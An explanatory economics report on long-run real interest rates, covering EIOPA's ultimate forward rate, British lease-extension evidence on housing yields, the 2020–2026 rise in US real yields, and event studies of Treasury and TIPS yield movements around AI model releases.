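The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) calculates the ultimate forward rate (UFR) each year. EIOPA's *Report on the Calculation of the UFR for 2025* (2024) describes it as the sum of an expected real rate and an expected inflation rate. The expected real rate is an average of past short-term real rates in a group of countries, starting in 1961. Expected inflation is usually the central bank's target, which is 2% for the euro. According to the consultancy Addactis, the UFR changes only when this sum differs from it by at least 0.15 percentage points, and then by exactly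 0.15 points.

EIOPA (2026) set the ultimate forward rate for the euro at 3.30% for 2027, the same as in each year since 2024. This corresponds to a real rate of about 1.3%. Actuarial Post's *EIOPA consults on methodology to derive UFR under SolvencyII* explains that the law requires the rate to be stable over time and to change only when long-term expectations change. Insurers therefore don't have to revalue distant obligations whenever prices move in a thinly traded market.

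EIOPA's formula for the ultimate forward rate estimates expected real rates from past rates, not from what investors expect. If investors became convinced tomorrow that real rates would average 10% from 2050, the ultimate forward rate would not change, because the calculation uses no long bond prices. Even the first year of 10% real rates would raise the historical average by only about 0.1 percentage points. A sixty-year euro forward rate taken from EIOPA's curve therefore reflects EIOPA's assumptions.

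### What leases on British flats imply

Most flats in England and Wales sell as leaseholds, which give the buyer the property for a fixed period, often 99, 125 or 999 years, while a freehold lasts forever. The difference in price between a leasehold flat and an otherwise identical freehold one is the present value of all the rent after the lease ends. *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel, 2014) used this difference to estimate how buyers discount payments a century or more away.

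They studied almost 1.4 million sales of flats in England and Wales between 2004 and 2013. Their regression compares flats sold in the same month and small postcode area, and controls for size, age, condition and other features. The discounts relative to freeholds were:

| Years left on the lease | Discount |
|---|---|
| 80–99 | 16% |
| 100–124 | 10% |
| 125–149 | 8% |
| 150–300 | 3% |
| 700 or more | About zero |

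Sales in Singapore gave similar results, with a 12% discount for leases of 96 to 100 years. Among 29,000 London flats advertised for rent, Giglio and colleagues found no systematic difference in rents between lease lengths, which eases the main worry that flats with shorter leases may simply be worse. Leases of 700 years sold at no discount, which also suggests that buyers don't object to leaseholds as such.

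If rents grow at a rate g and buyers discount them at a rate r, the discount on a lease of T years is

discount = e^(−(r − g)·T).

If a 100-year lease sells for 15% less than a freehold, r − g is 1.9%. Adding real rent growth of 0.7% gives the 2.6% that Giglio and colleagues report as an upper limit for r. The limit is approximate, since their estimate of a 10% discount for leases of 100 to 124 years would give about 2.8%. Both rates are far below the average real return on housing, which Giglio and colleagues put at 6.5% or more. At 6.5%, a 100-year lease would be only 0.3% cheaper than a freehold.

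The 2.6% is higher than a safe real rate because rents are risky and buyers want a premium for that risk. Giglio and colleagues found that real house prices fell by as much as 7% in the three years after the start of a financial crisis, and that they tended to move with consumption in 19 of 20 countries. British real yields at maturities of up to 25 years averaged 1.4% between 1998 and 2013, and subtracting that from 2.6% gives a housing premium of 1.2 percentage points. The forty-year real yield averaged 0.4% between 2006 and 2013, which gives a premium of 2.2 points. Both calculations use a safe rate to estimate the premium, so the leases can't provide an independent estimate of the safe rate.

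One also cannot use the premium estimated from ordinary housing returns. In *Climate Change and Long-Run Discount Rates*, Maggiori, Giglio and colleagues find that discount rates for property fall steeply with the horizon, which suggests that the premium for distant rents differs from that for near ones.

### Changes over time, from lease extensions

Comparing different flats may also be less reliable than it first appeared. Bäcker-Peral, Hazell and Mian (2025), in *Dynamics of the Long Term Housing Yield*, repeated the comparison with over 100 combinations of controls and got estimates of r − g plus any risk premium ranging from 1.8% to more than 10%. They instead use flats whose owners extended the lease, usually by 90 years. They measure how much each flat's price changed between a sale before the extension and a sale after it, and compare this with the change for similar nearby flats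 whose leases were not extended. Because the flat is the same at both dates, its permanent features cancel out.

The gain from an extension depends strongly on the long-run housing yield, which they define as

housing yield = safe real rate + housing risk premium − rent growth.

From about 131,000 lease extensions, Bäcker-Peral and colleagues estimate that this yield fell from about 5.2% in the early 2000s to 2.7% in 2024. Adding 90 years to a lease with 70 years left raises a flat's value by about 3% at the earlier yield and 16% at the later one. The estimates barely change with the choice of controls.

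If rents grow by 0.7% a year and the housing premium is one to two points, a yield of 2.7% implies a safe real rate of 1.4% to 2.4%. This is well above the 0.5% forward rate from fifty-year gilts, as one would expect if pension funds were holding down very long yields. But with a housing premium of 2.9 points, the implied safe rate would also be 0.5%, and the data can't rule that out.

The recent changes are more puzzling. From the start of 2022, a long-dated real forward rate on gilts rose by about 3.5 percentage points, while the housing yield stayed about the same. The rise may have come from something specific to gilts, such as weaker demand from pension funds. Investors may also have come to expect both higher real rates and faster rent growth, which would cancel out in the housing yield.

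The same cancellation limits what we can learn about AI from leases. In the simplest model by Chow and colleagues, real rates rise one for one with growth. If rents grew as fast as the economy and the risk premium didn't change, the housing yield would be the same with or without transformative AI.

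## Has the rise in real yields since 2020 come from expected short rates?

Higher expected short rates probably explain part of the rise in real yields since 2020. The ten-year US real yield rose from about −1% in 2021 to 2.9% in December 2026. In term-structure models, higher expected short rates account for between a third and a half of the rise in real forward rates up to 2025. In three widely used models, they account for more than half of the rise in ten-year yields in 2026. Nearly two-thirds of the increase in the ten-year real yield came before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause.

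### Real yields from 2020 to 2026

The Federal Reserve's yields for most of this period come from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* and the matching 20-year and 30-year series. Yields for the recent months come from ALFRED's 10-year and 20-year versions, and the December figure comes from EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

| US real yield, % | 10-year | 20-year | 30-year |
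|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 average | −0.60 | −0.31 | −0.10 |
| 2021 average | −0.92 | −0.43 | −0.20 |
| 2022 average | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 2024 average | 1.94 | 2.06 | 2.15 |
| May 2026 | 2.04 | 2.50 | 2.73 |
| September 2026 | 2.64 | 2.92 | – |
| 2 December 2026 | 2.91 | – | – |

By May 2026, the thirty-year real yield was higher than in any earlier month since the series began in 2010. In mid-August it was around 3%, close to an 18-year high (Robertson 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, a Reuters analysis). Ten- and thirty-year nominal yields peaked in early October at 5.34% and 5.69%, the highest since 2002.

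Real yields dipped in late October and then rose again. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) shows the ten-year real yield rising from 2.63% to 2.92% in ten days of November, and Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026) puts it slightly higher in early December. The ordinary thirty-year bond yielded 5.33% on 27 November. If thirty-year breakeven inflation equaled the ten-year figure of 2.15%, the thirty-year real yield was about 3.2%.

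Real yields have risen similarly in Britain and Germany, which is hard to explain with American causes alone. Robertson reports that in August, ten-year real yields in both countries were near their highest in more than a decade. Ten-year index-linked gilts yielded roughly −3% at the end of 2020 and 1.5% in March 2026, though about half a point of that rise reflects the coming change in the British price index. Germany no longer issues indexed bonds, but its ordinary ten-year yield rose from about −0.6% at the end of 2020 to 3.3% in late November 2026, according to Dow Jones' *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise* (2026). Some of that rise is compensation for higher inflation.

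### Which years account for the rise?

Forward rates show whether the rise concerns the next few years or the more distant future. The Federal Reserve's figures are yields on coupon bonds, so the forward-rate formula can't be applied to them directly. The estimates below assume a constant forward rate within each decade, and use the three rates at which ten-, twenty- and thirty-year bonds with coupons equal to those yields would trade at face value. For May 2026, applying the formula directly to the yields would have made the two later forward rates about 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points too low.

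| Real rate for | 2020 | 2024 | May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0 to 10 | −0.6% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Years 10 to 20 | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Years 20 to 30 | 0.3% | 2.4% | 3.4% | – |

From 2020 to May 2026, the forward rates for the second and third decades each rose by 3.1 percentage points, while the rate for the first decade rose by 2.6. Until 2024, the rates for all three decades rose by similar amounts. Between 2024 and May 2026, the ten-year yield hardly changed, but the forward rates for the later decades rose by about a point. Over the summer of 2026, the rate for the first decade rose by 0.6 points and the rate for the second by 0.2.

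The period from 2024 to May 2026 most closely matches what we would expect if investors had started to think that AI would raise real rates in the late 2030s and beyond. Measurement error is unlikely to explain it, since the thirty-year yield would have to be wrong by about 0.3 points to produce a one-point rise in the last row. But the same pattern would appear if investors had started to demand a higher term premium on long bonds.

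### How the models split the rise

The real forward rate for years 5 to 10 rose by 2.9 percentage points between the end of 2020 and September 2025, from about −0.6% to the 2.3% implied by five- and ten-year TIPS yields of roughly 1.3% and 1.8%. The four estimates of the expected real short rate over the same horizon used by Christensen and Rudebusch rose by 1.0 to 1.5 points from their lows, a third to a half as much. The rest is mostly term premium, although models that assume a fixed long-run average tend to overstate the term premium's share.

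Economists at the Federal Reserve Board put even more weight on premia. FindKnowDo's *Fed Staff Economists Attribute "Far-Forward Interest Rate" Rise to Real Risk Premiums* summarises their study of the nominal forward rate between nine and ten years ahead. This rate had its largest five-year increase since the early 1980s and stayed high even as the Federal Reserve cut its policy rate by 1.75 points. They argue that investors see a greater risk of adverse supply shocks, such as a sudden energy shortage. This risk would raise the term premium because such shocks could push interest rates up while the economy is weak. If they are right, much of the rise in distant forward rates is weak evidence of higher expected short rates.

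The models give a different picture of 2026. Tom Lawler, a housing economist whose note appears in McBride's *Lawler* (2026), compared three models' estimates for the end of 2025 and 16 October 2026:

- The New York Fed's model attributes almost all of the rise in ten-year nominal yields to higher expected short rates.
- So does the San Francisco Fed's model, although it puts the level of the term premium much higher than the others do.
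- The Federal Reserve Board's Kim–Wright model attributes slightly less than half of the rise to the term premium.

The results also depend on the dates compared. RSM's *Market Minute* (2026), which doesn't name its model, puts the ten-year term premium at 0.50 percentage points in October 2025, 0.96 on 9 October 2026 and 0.75 a week later. The ten-year yield rose from about 4% to 5.1% over the year, so the premium accounts for about a quarter of the rise. If the comparison had ended a week earlier, the estimated increase in the premium would have been almost twice as large.

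In 2026, investors mostly raised their expectations of real rates rather than inflation. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, shows that the increase in ten-year yields from late February to September was mainly in TIPS yields, and Lawler finds that breakeven inflation barely rose between the end of 2025 and mid-October. Lawler concludes that investors now expect a higher neutral real rate (r-star). The models' figures alone don't establish this, because the average short rate expected over ten years also rises if investors expect a few years of tight monetary policy. The forward rate for years 10 to 20 changed little, which suggests that investors revised their expectations for those years much less.

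Part of November's rise may reflect the poor liquidity of TIPS. According to *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, the ten-year nominal yield was 4.94% on both 30 October and 27 November, while the real yield rose from 2.60% to 2.79%. Oil prices had fallen, and investors were less worried about inflation. But AI shares had also fallen sharply, and one fund manager said that in a panic, investors consider ordinary Treasuries much easier to sell than TIPS. A large TIPS fund run by BlackRock had outflows of about $200 million that month, after taking in $880 million in April. If investors wanted ordinary Treasuries for their liquidity, some of the rise in the real yield was a liquidity premium.

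### Surveys and macroeconomic estimates of r-star

Surveys and macroeconomic models also show that r-star has risen, but they disagree about how much.

| Estimate of US r-star | Period | Rise, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Chip survey of forecasters | 2020–2025 | 1.0 |
| Federal Reserve policymakers' median | 2020–2025 | 0.5 |
| Four term-structure models | Lows in 2020–21 to September 2025 | 1.0 to 1.5 |
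| Del Negro, Elbarmi and Pham | Since 2019 | A little over 1 |
| Laubach–Williams model | 2019–2024 | 0.5 |
| Holston–Laubach–Williams model | 2019–2024 | 0.25 |

The last two models infer r-star from how output and inflation respond to interest rates, so they could entirely miss expectations about real rates in the 2040s. MNI's *R-Star Likely Rose Post-Pandemic* reports on a post that New York Fed president John Williams, a co-author of both models, wrote with a colleague. The Holston–Laubach–Williams estimate rose above 1% before falling to about 0.75%.

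Marco Del Negro, Elena Elbarmi and Michael Pham, also of the New York Fed, estimate global r-star in Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑Pandemic Global R* (2026). Their model uses short- and long-term yields and inflation from several countries, and splits each series into a slow trend and temporary movements. They define global r-star as the trend that real rates in all the countries share. It has risen since the pandemic but remains well below its level before the 1990s. Christensen and Rudebusch note that the US rise of a little more than one percentage point is statistically significant, which is unusual for estimates of r-star. The model's estimates are not fully independent of the bond-based ones, because the model also uses long-term yields.

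For the AI question, the cause of the rise matters more than its size. Bloomberg's *Government Bonds’ Shrinking Appeal Has Cost, New York Fed Says* (2026) reports that the New York Fed attributes the rise mainly to a fall in the convenience yield, meaning that investors value government bonds less for their safety and liquidity. A lower convenience yield can raise the real short rate on government debt, so investors may be right to expect higher short rates. But the AI argument concerns the return on assets without a convenience yield, which need not have changed.

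In *Are Financial Markets Good Predictors of R‑Star?* (2025), Sophia Cho and Williams also warn against concluding from higher forward rates that the era of low r-star is over. The forecasting record supports them, since forward rates were far too high in 2000 and have proved too low since 2020.

### Explanations for the rise

An explanation has to fit both when real yields rose and at which maturities. Expected policy tightening fits the summer of 2026 well. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley expected the Federal Reserve to raise its policy rate by 0.5 percentage points by March 2027, and Bank of America expected 0.75. An increase of 0.75 points lasting three years would add about 0.2 points to the ten-year yield and nothing to the forward rate for years 10 to 20. In early December the two-year Treasury yield was 4.86%, nearly a point above the top of the policy rate's target range, so investors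 may have expected larger increases than the banks did.

The end of central-bank bond buying explains the earlier rise in distant forward rates better than tightening does. The forward rate for years 20 to 30 rose from 0.3% in 2021 to about 2% in 2023, and few people would have expected the rate increases of 2022 to last until the 2040s. The Federal Reserve bought huge amounts of Treasuries in 2020 and 2021, then began shrinking its holdings in June 2022. That left private investors with more long bonds to hold, which tends to raise the term premium. Abrahams and colleagues found that announcements of earlier purchases lowered ten-year indexed yields by a total of 1.3 percentage points, so an effect of about a point in the other direction is plausible. But the Federal Reserve stopped shrinking its holdings in December 2025, so this is a poor explanation for the increase in 2026.

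Government deficits have a longer-lasting effect. Robertson puts the US deficit at about 6% of GDP in 2026, up from 4.6% in 2019. Christensen and Rudebusch cite Thomas Laubach's estimate that each extra point on the projected deficit raises long-term real rates by about 0.25 points. If projected deficits have risen as much as the actual one, long-term real rates would be 0.35 points higher. Christensen and Rudebusch get a similar answer from their own test. They add up the changes in r-star around 52 pieces of fiscal news, from election results to official cost estimates, and find that these account for about 20% of the rise up to September 2025. They think 20% is probably too high, because they chose the events generously.

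The US Treasury can also influence yields by changing which bonds investors have to hold. In August 2026, news that it would buy back bonds lowered long yields at first. *Yield Curve Pre- and Post-Buyback* (Chinn, 2026) shows that within ten days almost the whole yield curve was higher than before. This is only weak evidence against the importance of supply, because other news arrived in the meantime.

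#### Borrowing for AI and expecting transformative AI

Technology companies' borrowing has received the most attention in 2026. Robertson reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. At that pace, they would issue about $350 billion for the full year, less than a fifth of the US budget deficit of $1.9 trillion. Jacob Manoukian, a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank, suggested that AI-related issuance could reach half of the Treasury's issuance of coupon bonds by the end of the year, but that would require much faster borrowing or a different way of counting.

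A company that borrows to build data centres raises the demand for savings today. Its lenders need only believe it will repay them, and may expect nothing more from AI than profitable software. If the building boom ends by the early 2030s, its direct effect on real short rates should end too. People who expect transformative AI in the 2040s would want to save less for those years, which would raise distant forward rates even without corporate borrowing.

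The summer's rise was concentrated in the first ten years, so it fits a borrowing boom better than new expectations about the 2040s. Lawler also notes that expected real rates started rising at about the same time as the borrowing needs of the AI build-out. But many other things changed in 2026, including energy prices after the Iran war began. The distinction is also imperfect, because large sales of long-dated corporate bonds can raise the term premium on distant forward rates.

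The evidence from falls in AI shares is mixed. RSM's estimate of the term premium fell by 0.2 points in one week of October, when investors began to doubt the companies that rent out computing power for AI. In November AI shares fell again, but real yields rose. If hopes for AI were the main influence on real yields, they should have fallen, although a growing liquidity premium and expected rate increases could have hidden the effect.

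#### Expected growth

Manoukian also thinks bond investors may be anticipating faster productivity growth from AI, which he presents as a neglected, more optimistic interpretation of rising yields (Yasmin 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). He does not estimate how much of the rise it explains.

*AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026) reports that strategists at the Dutch bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long yields to AI, and more to inflation and deficits. Of AI's share, they attribute about 70% to expected productivity and 25% to corporate debt. For a one-point rise in yields, that is 0.14 points from productivity and 0.05 from debt. The article doesn't explain how ING calculated these shares, so they are best treated as informed opinion. ING also points out that the ten-year real yield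 reached 4% during the dot-com boom, well above its recent level of about 2.9%. However, the early liquidity premium on TIPS may have inflated the 4% figure by up to a point.

*Wall Street Expectations for Treasury Yields* (Chinn, 2026) reports that economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2026 gave better growth as one reason for higher yields, along with inflation and worries about public debt. But forecasts of long-run growth have changed little. The median Federal Reserve policymaker expected long-run growth of 1.8% a year both at the end of 2020 and in September 2025. In the data of Chow and colleagues, a one-point rise in expected growth goes with a rise in real rates of at most 0.9 points, so expected growth would have had to rise by more than three points to explain all of the 3.1-point increase in distant forward rates.

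A median forecast could miss a small chance of very fast growth, so this doesn't rule out an effect from transformative AI. Some policymakers have already adjusted their views modestly for AI. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, who raised his estimate of r-star slightly because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the Fed chair, expects AI to hold down inflation, which they take to imply a lower r-star. Their own estimates of r-star fell around the release dates of new AI models.

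## What happens to expected real rates when AI models are released?

Real yields have tended to fall in the weeks around major AI releases. If each release persuaded investors that transformative AI was closer, yields would be expected to rise. In four term-structure models, the expected real short rate five to ten years ahead fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points over the days around 26 releases. The real forward rate for the same years fell about twice as much, so premia accounted for roughly half of its fall. It is unlikely, but possible, that the falls were due to chance alone, and nobody has established what caused them.

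### Why changes are easier to read than levels

Many of the distortions in bond yields hardly change from one week to the next. If poor liquidity adds 0.4 percentage points to a TIPS yield on both Monday and Friday, it doesn't affect the change between them. The effect of the choice of price index also cancels out, as does most of the error from assuming the wrong long-run average in a model. Economists therefore often use event studies, which measure how prices change around dates when news arrived and then average or add up the changes. The four daily series that Christensen and Rudebusch use differ by about a percentage point in level, but their total changes around AI releases differ by only 0.12 points.

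Other news is harder to cancel out. On 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell said that interest-rate increases might slow as soon as December. Long yields fell, surely more because of his speech than because of ChatGPT, which few investors had heard of. Averaging over many releases reduces this noise, but only slowly. Based on Christensen and Rudebusch's figures, the ten-year Treasury yield typically moves by about 6 basis points a day around AI releases, or about 34 over 31 trading days. The average over 30 separate windows of that length would still have a standard error of about 6 basis points, so a true effect of 10 basis points would be only just detectable.

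Premia can also move quickly, as they did in the gilt crisis of 2022. An event study based on yields alone would treat such movements as changes in expectations.

The convexity effect also changes if investors revise the probability of very high rates. In the earlier example, real rates in years 10 to 30 average 15% if AI arrives and 2% otherwise. If the probability of AI falls from 20% to 18.2%, the expected short rate falls by 0.23 percentage points, but the forward rate falls by only 0.10. A change in the forward rate can therefore be less than half the change in the expected short rate.

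Finally, prices respond only to what investors hadn't expected. An impressive new model can be bad news about AI if investors expected a better one. If investors forecast well, good and bad surprises should roughly balance over many releases, and the average change in yields should be close to zero however much progress in AI they expect. If yields consistently fall around releases, then either the releases kept surprising investors in the same direction, premia kept falling, or something else happened at the same times.

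### Thirty releases between 2022 and 2025

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi study 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new model. They chose these companies because their models ranked most consistently near the top of a public chatbot leaderboard based on users' preferences. The yields come from the Federal Reserve's fitted curves, with maturities of up to 30 years for ordinary Treasuries and 20 years for TIPS.

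The shorter windows run from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, and the longer ones from 30 days before to 30 days after. The windows start early because some people see the models before the public does. The research organisation METR, for example, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before its release.

More than half of the releases came in 2025, so many windows overlap. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 three days later, which makes 26 February both two days after one release and one day before another. To divide up the change in yields on such days, Andrews and Farboodi run a regression that amounts to

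Δy_t = Σ α_j·N_j(t) + ε_t.

Here Δy_t is the change in a yield on day t, and N_j(t) is the number of releases that occurred j days before day t, with negative j for releases after day t. The coefficient α_j is the usual change at that distance from a release, and the sum of the coefficients across the window is the total change around a release. This assumes that the effects of overlapping releases add together. If some releases matter more than others, the coefficients mix their effects in a way that is hard to interpret.

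Treasury yields fell around AI model releases by more than ten basis points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after the release. TIPS yields also fell. In the regressions, the falls usually begin 10 to 15 trading days before the release, which is consistent with news leaking but also with an unrelated cause.

#### Could the falls be chance?

Andrews and Farboodi use two main tests. One is a permutation test, which replaces the release dates with random trading days, keeping the number in each calendar year the same, and repeats the calculation 5,000 times. The p-value is the probability that random dates would produce a change at least as extreme as the observed one. The test assumes that releases are timed randomly within each year, which would be wrong if companies hurried to release models after their rivals did.

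The time-shift test allows for such clustering. It keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. But it assumes that changes in yields follow the same statistical pattern throughout. It also needs 199 days of data after the last release, so it leaves out the eight releases after 7 July 2025 and is more likely to miss a real effect.

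For ten-year TIPS and the shorter windows, the p-value is 0.01 in the permutation test and 0.07 in the time-shift test. With the longer windows, the p-values rise to 0.08 and 0.21. But testing many maturities gives chance many opportunities to produce a striking result. To correct for this, Andrews and Farboodi take the most extreme change at any maturity, for Treasuries and TIPS together, and compare it with the most extreme changes that the placebo data produce. The corrected p-values are:

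| Releases | Permutation, ±15 days | Permutation, ±30 days | Time shift, ±15 days | Time shift, ±30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 17 "faster" releases | 0.007 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 13 "slower" releases | 0.98 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The evidence across all 30 releases is suggestive rather than strong, and the results depend on the length of the window. Doubling the smaller of each test's two p-values to allow for the choice of window gives 0.08 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test.

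#### Good and bad news about AI progress

The evidence is stronger for releases that were good news about AI progress. To identify them, Andrews and Farboodi use Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. More than 1,900 people there have forecast when the first general AI system will appear. Andrews and Farboodi classify a release as "faster" if the median forecast moved to an earlier date around the release, and "slower" if it moved to a later one. Yields fell substantially around the "faster" releases. Changes around the "slower" ones were smaller and could easily be due to chance.

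A significant fall in one group and an insignificant fall in the other don't prove that the groups differ. For a more direct test, Andrews and Farboodi rank the releases by the change in the Metaculus forecast and by the change in yields, then correlate the two rankings. With the shorter windows, the correlation is 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, so real yields tended to fall more when forecasters brought their dates forward by more. The p-value for all maturities together is 0.003. With the longer windows, the correlation falls to 0.22 and the p-value rises to 0.44.

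Yields did not rise around bad news about AI, although they should have if good news lowers them. This may be because even the slower releases were mildly good news in other respects. The Metaculus probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the slower releases and 1.3 points around the faster ones. But this probability was already above 95% by autumn 2023, so almost all of this evidence comes from the first few releases.

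#### Which maturities moved?

The AI argument depends more on rates in the 2030s and 2040s than on those in the next few years. Andrews and Farboodi use TIPS to calculate real forward rates for periods that start ten years ahead and end no more than twenty years ahead. Over the longer windows, these rates fell by about 0.10 percentage points more around the average release than around other dates. Only about 1% of random sets of dates produced a larger fall.

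Greater uncertainty about long-run growth doesn't seem to explain the fall in forward rates. If releases had made investors much less certain about it, forward rates for longer periods should have fallen more, because a mistake about growth compounds over time. But the rates fell by nearly the same amount whether the period ended in year 11 or year 20.

In a simple model where investors share all risks, a fall of 0.10 points corresponds to a reduction of about 0.05 points in expected annual growth, if risk aversion is 2. It could instead correspond to a reduction of 0.10 points in the annual probability of extinction or a world without scarcity. Over 30 releases, these reductions add up to 1.5 and 2.9 points, which seem implausibly large. The totals are probably too high because the simple averages behind them count many days more than once. Thirty 61-day windows contain 1,830 days, but the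 whole period has only about 800 trading days.

A lower chance of extinction or unlimited abundance can't be the whole explanation. Either outcome would make ordinary and indexed bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability would not change the ratio of their prices. But ordinary Treasuries rose in price relative to TIPS at maturities of nine years and over, which suggests that investors also lowered their long-run inflation forecasts or the premium they wanted for inflation risk.

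Real yields fell most at short maturities around the faster releases. This looks more like a change in the outlook for the economy and monetary policy over the next few years than a change in beliefs about the 2040s. But forward rates beyond ten years also fell, so the near-term outlook can't be the whole explanation.

#### How robust are the results?

Some of the early releases coincided with major financial news. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when investors were rushing into Treasuries. Andrews and Farboodi therefore repeat the analysis, leaving out each possible set of one, two or three releases in turn. Yields still fall around the remaining faster releases, but the fall is not statistically significant when some pairs and trios are left out.

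The falls also remain, at least at long maturities, after controlling for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news. Comparing the releases with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions instead of random days makes little difference. The estimates for faster releases have the same sign in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but are less precise within each year.

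Share prices provide no evidence that investors learned something important from the releases. The S&P 500 and the shares of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, behaved around release dates much as they do around random dates. This is weak evidence against an effect on bonds, because better AI can help some companies and hurt others, and Nvidia's shares are so volatile that only a large reaction would stand out.

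#### What changed from the 2025 version?

The first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), covered only 2023 and 2024 and included the Chinese company DeepSeek. It used simple averages over 17 release dates instead of a regression and didn't separate good news from bad. Long-term Treasury yields fell by more than 12 basis points over the 31-day windows, with a p-value of 0.02 for twenty-year bonds. Over 11-day windows, the p-value was 0.11.

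The 2025 version also tested whether yields moved more than usual around releases, in either direction, and found that they didn't. This is only weak evidence that releases lack important news, because seventeen dates are far too few to detect the difference that a true effect of −12 basis points would make. Yield changes over a window have a standard deviation of 34 basis points, so such an effect would raise their average size only from about 27 to 29 basis points.

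Several release dates changed between the versions, because a model often becomes available in stages. The 2025 version dates xAI's Grok 1.5 to 28 March 2024, and the 2026 version dates it to 15 May. The date for OpenAI's o1 moved from December 2024 to September, when a preview appeared. The date for Google's Gemini 2.0 moved from December 2024 to the end of January 2025, and Christensen and Rudebusch moved it back. A shift of several weeks can put a release in a different window. The similar results in both versions are reassuring, but the choice of dates adds further uncertainty that the p-values don't include.

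The conclusions also became more cautious. In 2025, Andrews and Farboodi inferred that investors had lowered their expectations of growth, their estimates of extinction risk, or both. In 2026, they concluded that investors take transformative AI seriously, but that the data aren't enough to tell whether the falls reflect higher or lower expected growth.

### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in the main study are closed, so their developers control access to them. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, adds open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. His sample runs from late 2022 to August 2025 and has 24 closed releases and 23 open ones from companies such as Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. He uses 31-day windows and a regression that accounts for overlap between windows and for the trend in yields.

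| Change in 30-year yield, in basis points | Closed releases | Open releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Treasuries | −13 to −18 | +11 to +15 | 27 to 30 |
| TIPS | −7 to −10 | +7 to +9 | 15 to 18 |

When Björkegren pools all the releases, the average effect is close to zero. So even if each kind of release moves yields, AI releases as a whole may have had little effect on the level of long-term rates.

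The difference between open and closed releases is better established than the rise in yields around open ones. For ordinary Treasuries, the difference has a p-value below 0.01. The rise has p-values of 0.04 to 0.08 for ordinary Treasuries and 0.08 to 0.19 for TIPS, and in several checks it is hard to distinguish from the general upward trend in yields.

Open models tend to be less capable than the best closed ones, and many come from China. Björkegren tests whether these differences explain the contrast. He finds no consistent pattern when he divides the releases by users' ratings, by distance from the best model available or, for the open ones, by country. He also finds little difference between releases that brought Metaculus forecasts forward and those that pushed them back. This last finding conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's results, although he uses a different set of releases.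 When they add 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fall around the faster releases, but the result is less significant.

Investors might reasonably respond differently to open and closed AI models. If many firms can build on an open model, they may want to borrow and invest more, which would raise real rates. The gains from closed models may go mainly to the few companies that own them. But open and closed releases are often so close together that their effects are hard to separate. Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July 2023, and Meta released the open-weight Llama 2 a week later, so their 31-day windows share 26 days. With only about two dozen releases of each kind, the contrast could be partly due to when the releases happened to occur.

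### Did expected short rates fall, or premia?

The studies so far measure yields and forward rates, which include premia. Christensen and Rudebusch instead use their four daily estimates of the expected real short rate five to ten years ahead. They take the 26 release dates up to September 2025 from Andrews and Farboodi's list. For each release, they count only the changes in the estimates on the day before, the day of and the day after, which gives 75 trading days in total.

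All four estimates fell over these days. Applying their average daily changes to the 75 days also gives the real forward rate for years 5 to 10, which fell by about 0.63 points, and so the share of that fall that comes from expected short rates:

| Model | Total change in expected real short rate, in points | t-statistic | Share of the fall in the forward rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen and colleagues, ordinary bonds and TIPS | −0.27 | −1.9 | 43% |
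| D'Amico and colleagues, with surveys | −0.35 | −1.7 | 56% |
| TIPS only, no liquidity adjustment | −0.26 | −2.0 | 42% |
| TIPS only, with liquidity adjustment | −0.23 | −1.6 | 37% |

The falls are spread fairly evenly over the releases. Only one estimate is significant at the 5% level, and two more at the 10% level. The overall rise in these estimates since 2020 must have happened on other days, much of it before the first release.

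Premia account for the remaining 44% to 63% of the fall in the forward rate. The bond investor PIMCO studied 43 days since January 2023 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek released important models. The real forward rate for years 5 to 10 fell by a total of about one percentage point on those days, but rose by about one point over the whole period. PIMCO attributes a similar share, around half, of the fall in long-term yields to lower term premia. It uses the Federal Reserve staff model, which is the D'Amico model in the table, so its estimate isn't independent confirmation.

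The even split is less certain than this agreement suggests. The fall in the forward rate has a t-statistic of −1.5, so any estimate of how it splits is imprecise. The models also assume that shocks fade, so they would attribute too much of any permanent change to premia. The split may also depend on the sample used to fit the models, as Li found for monetary policy surprises.

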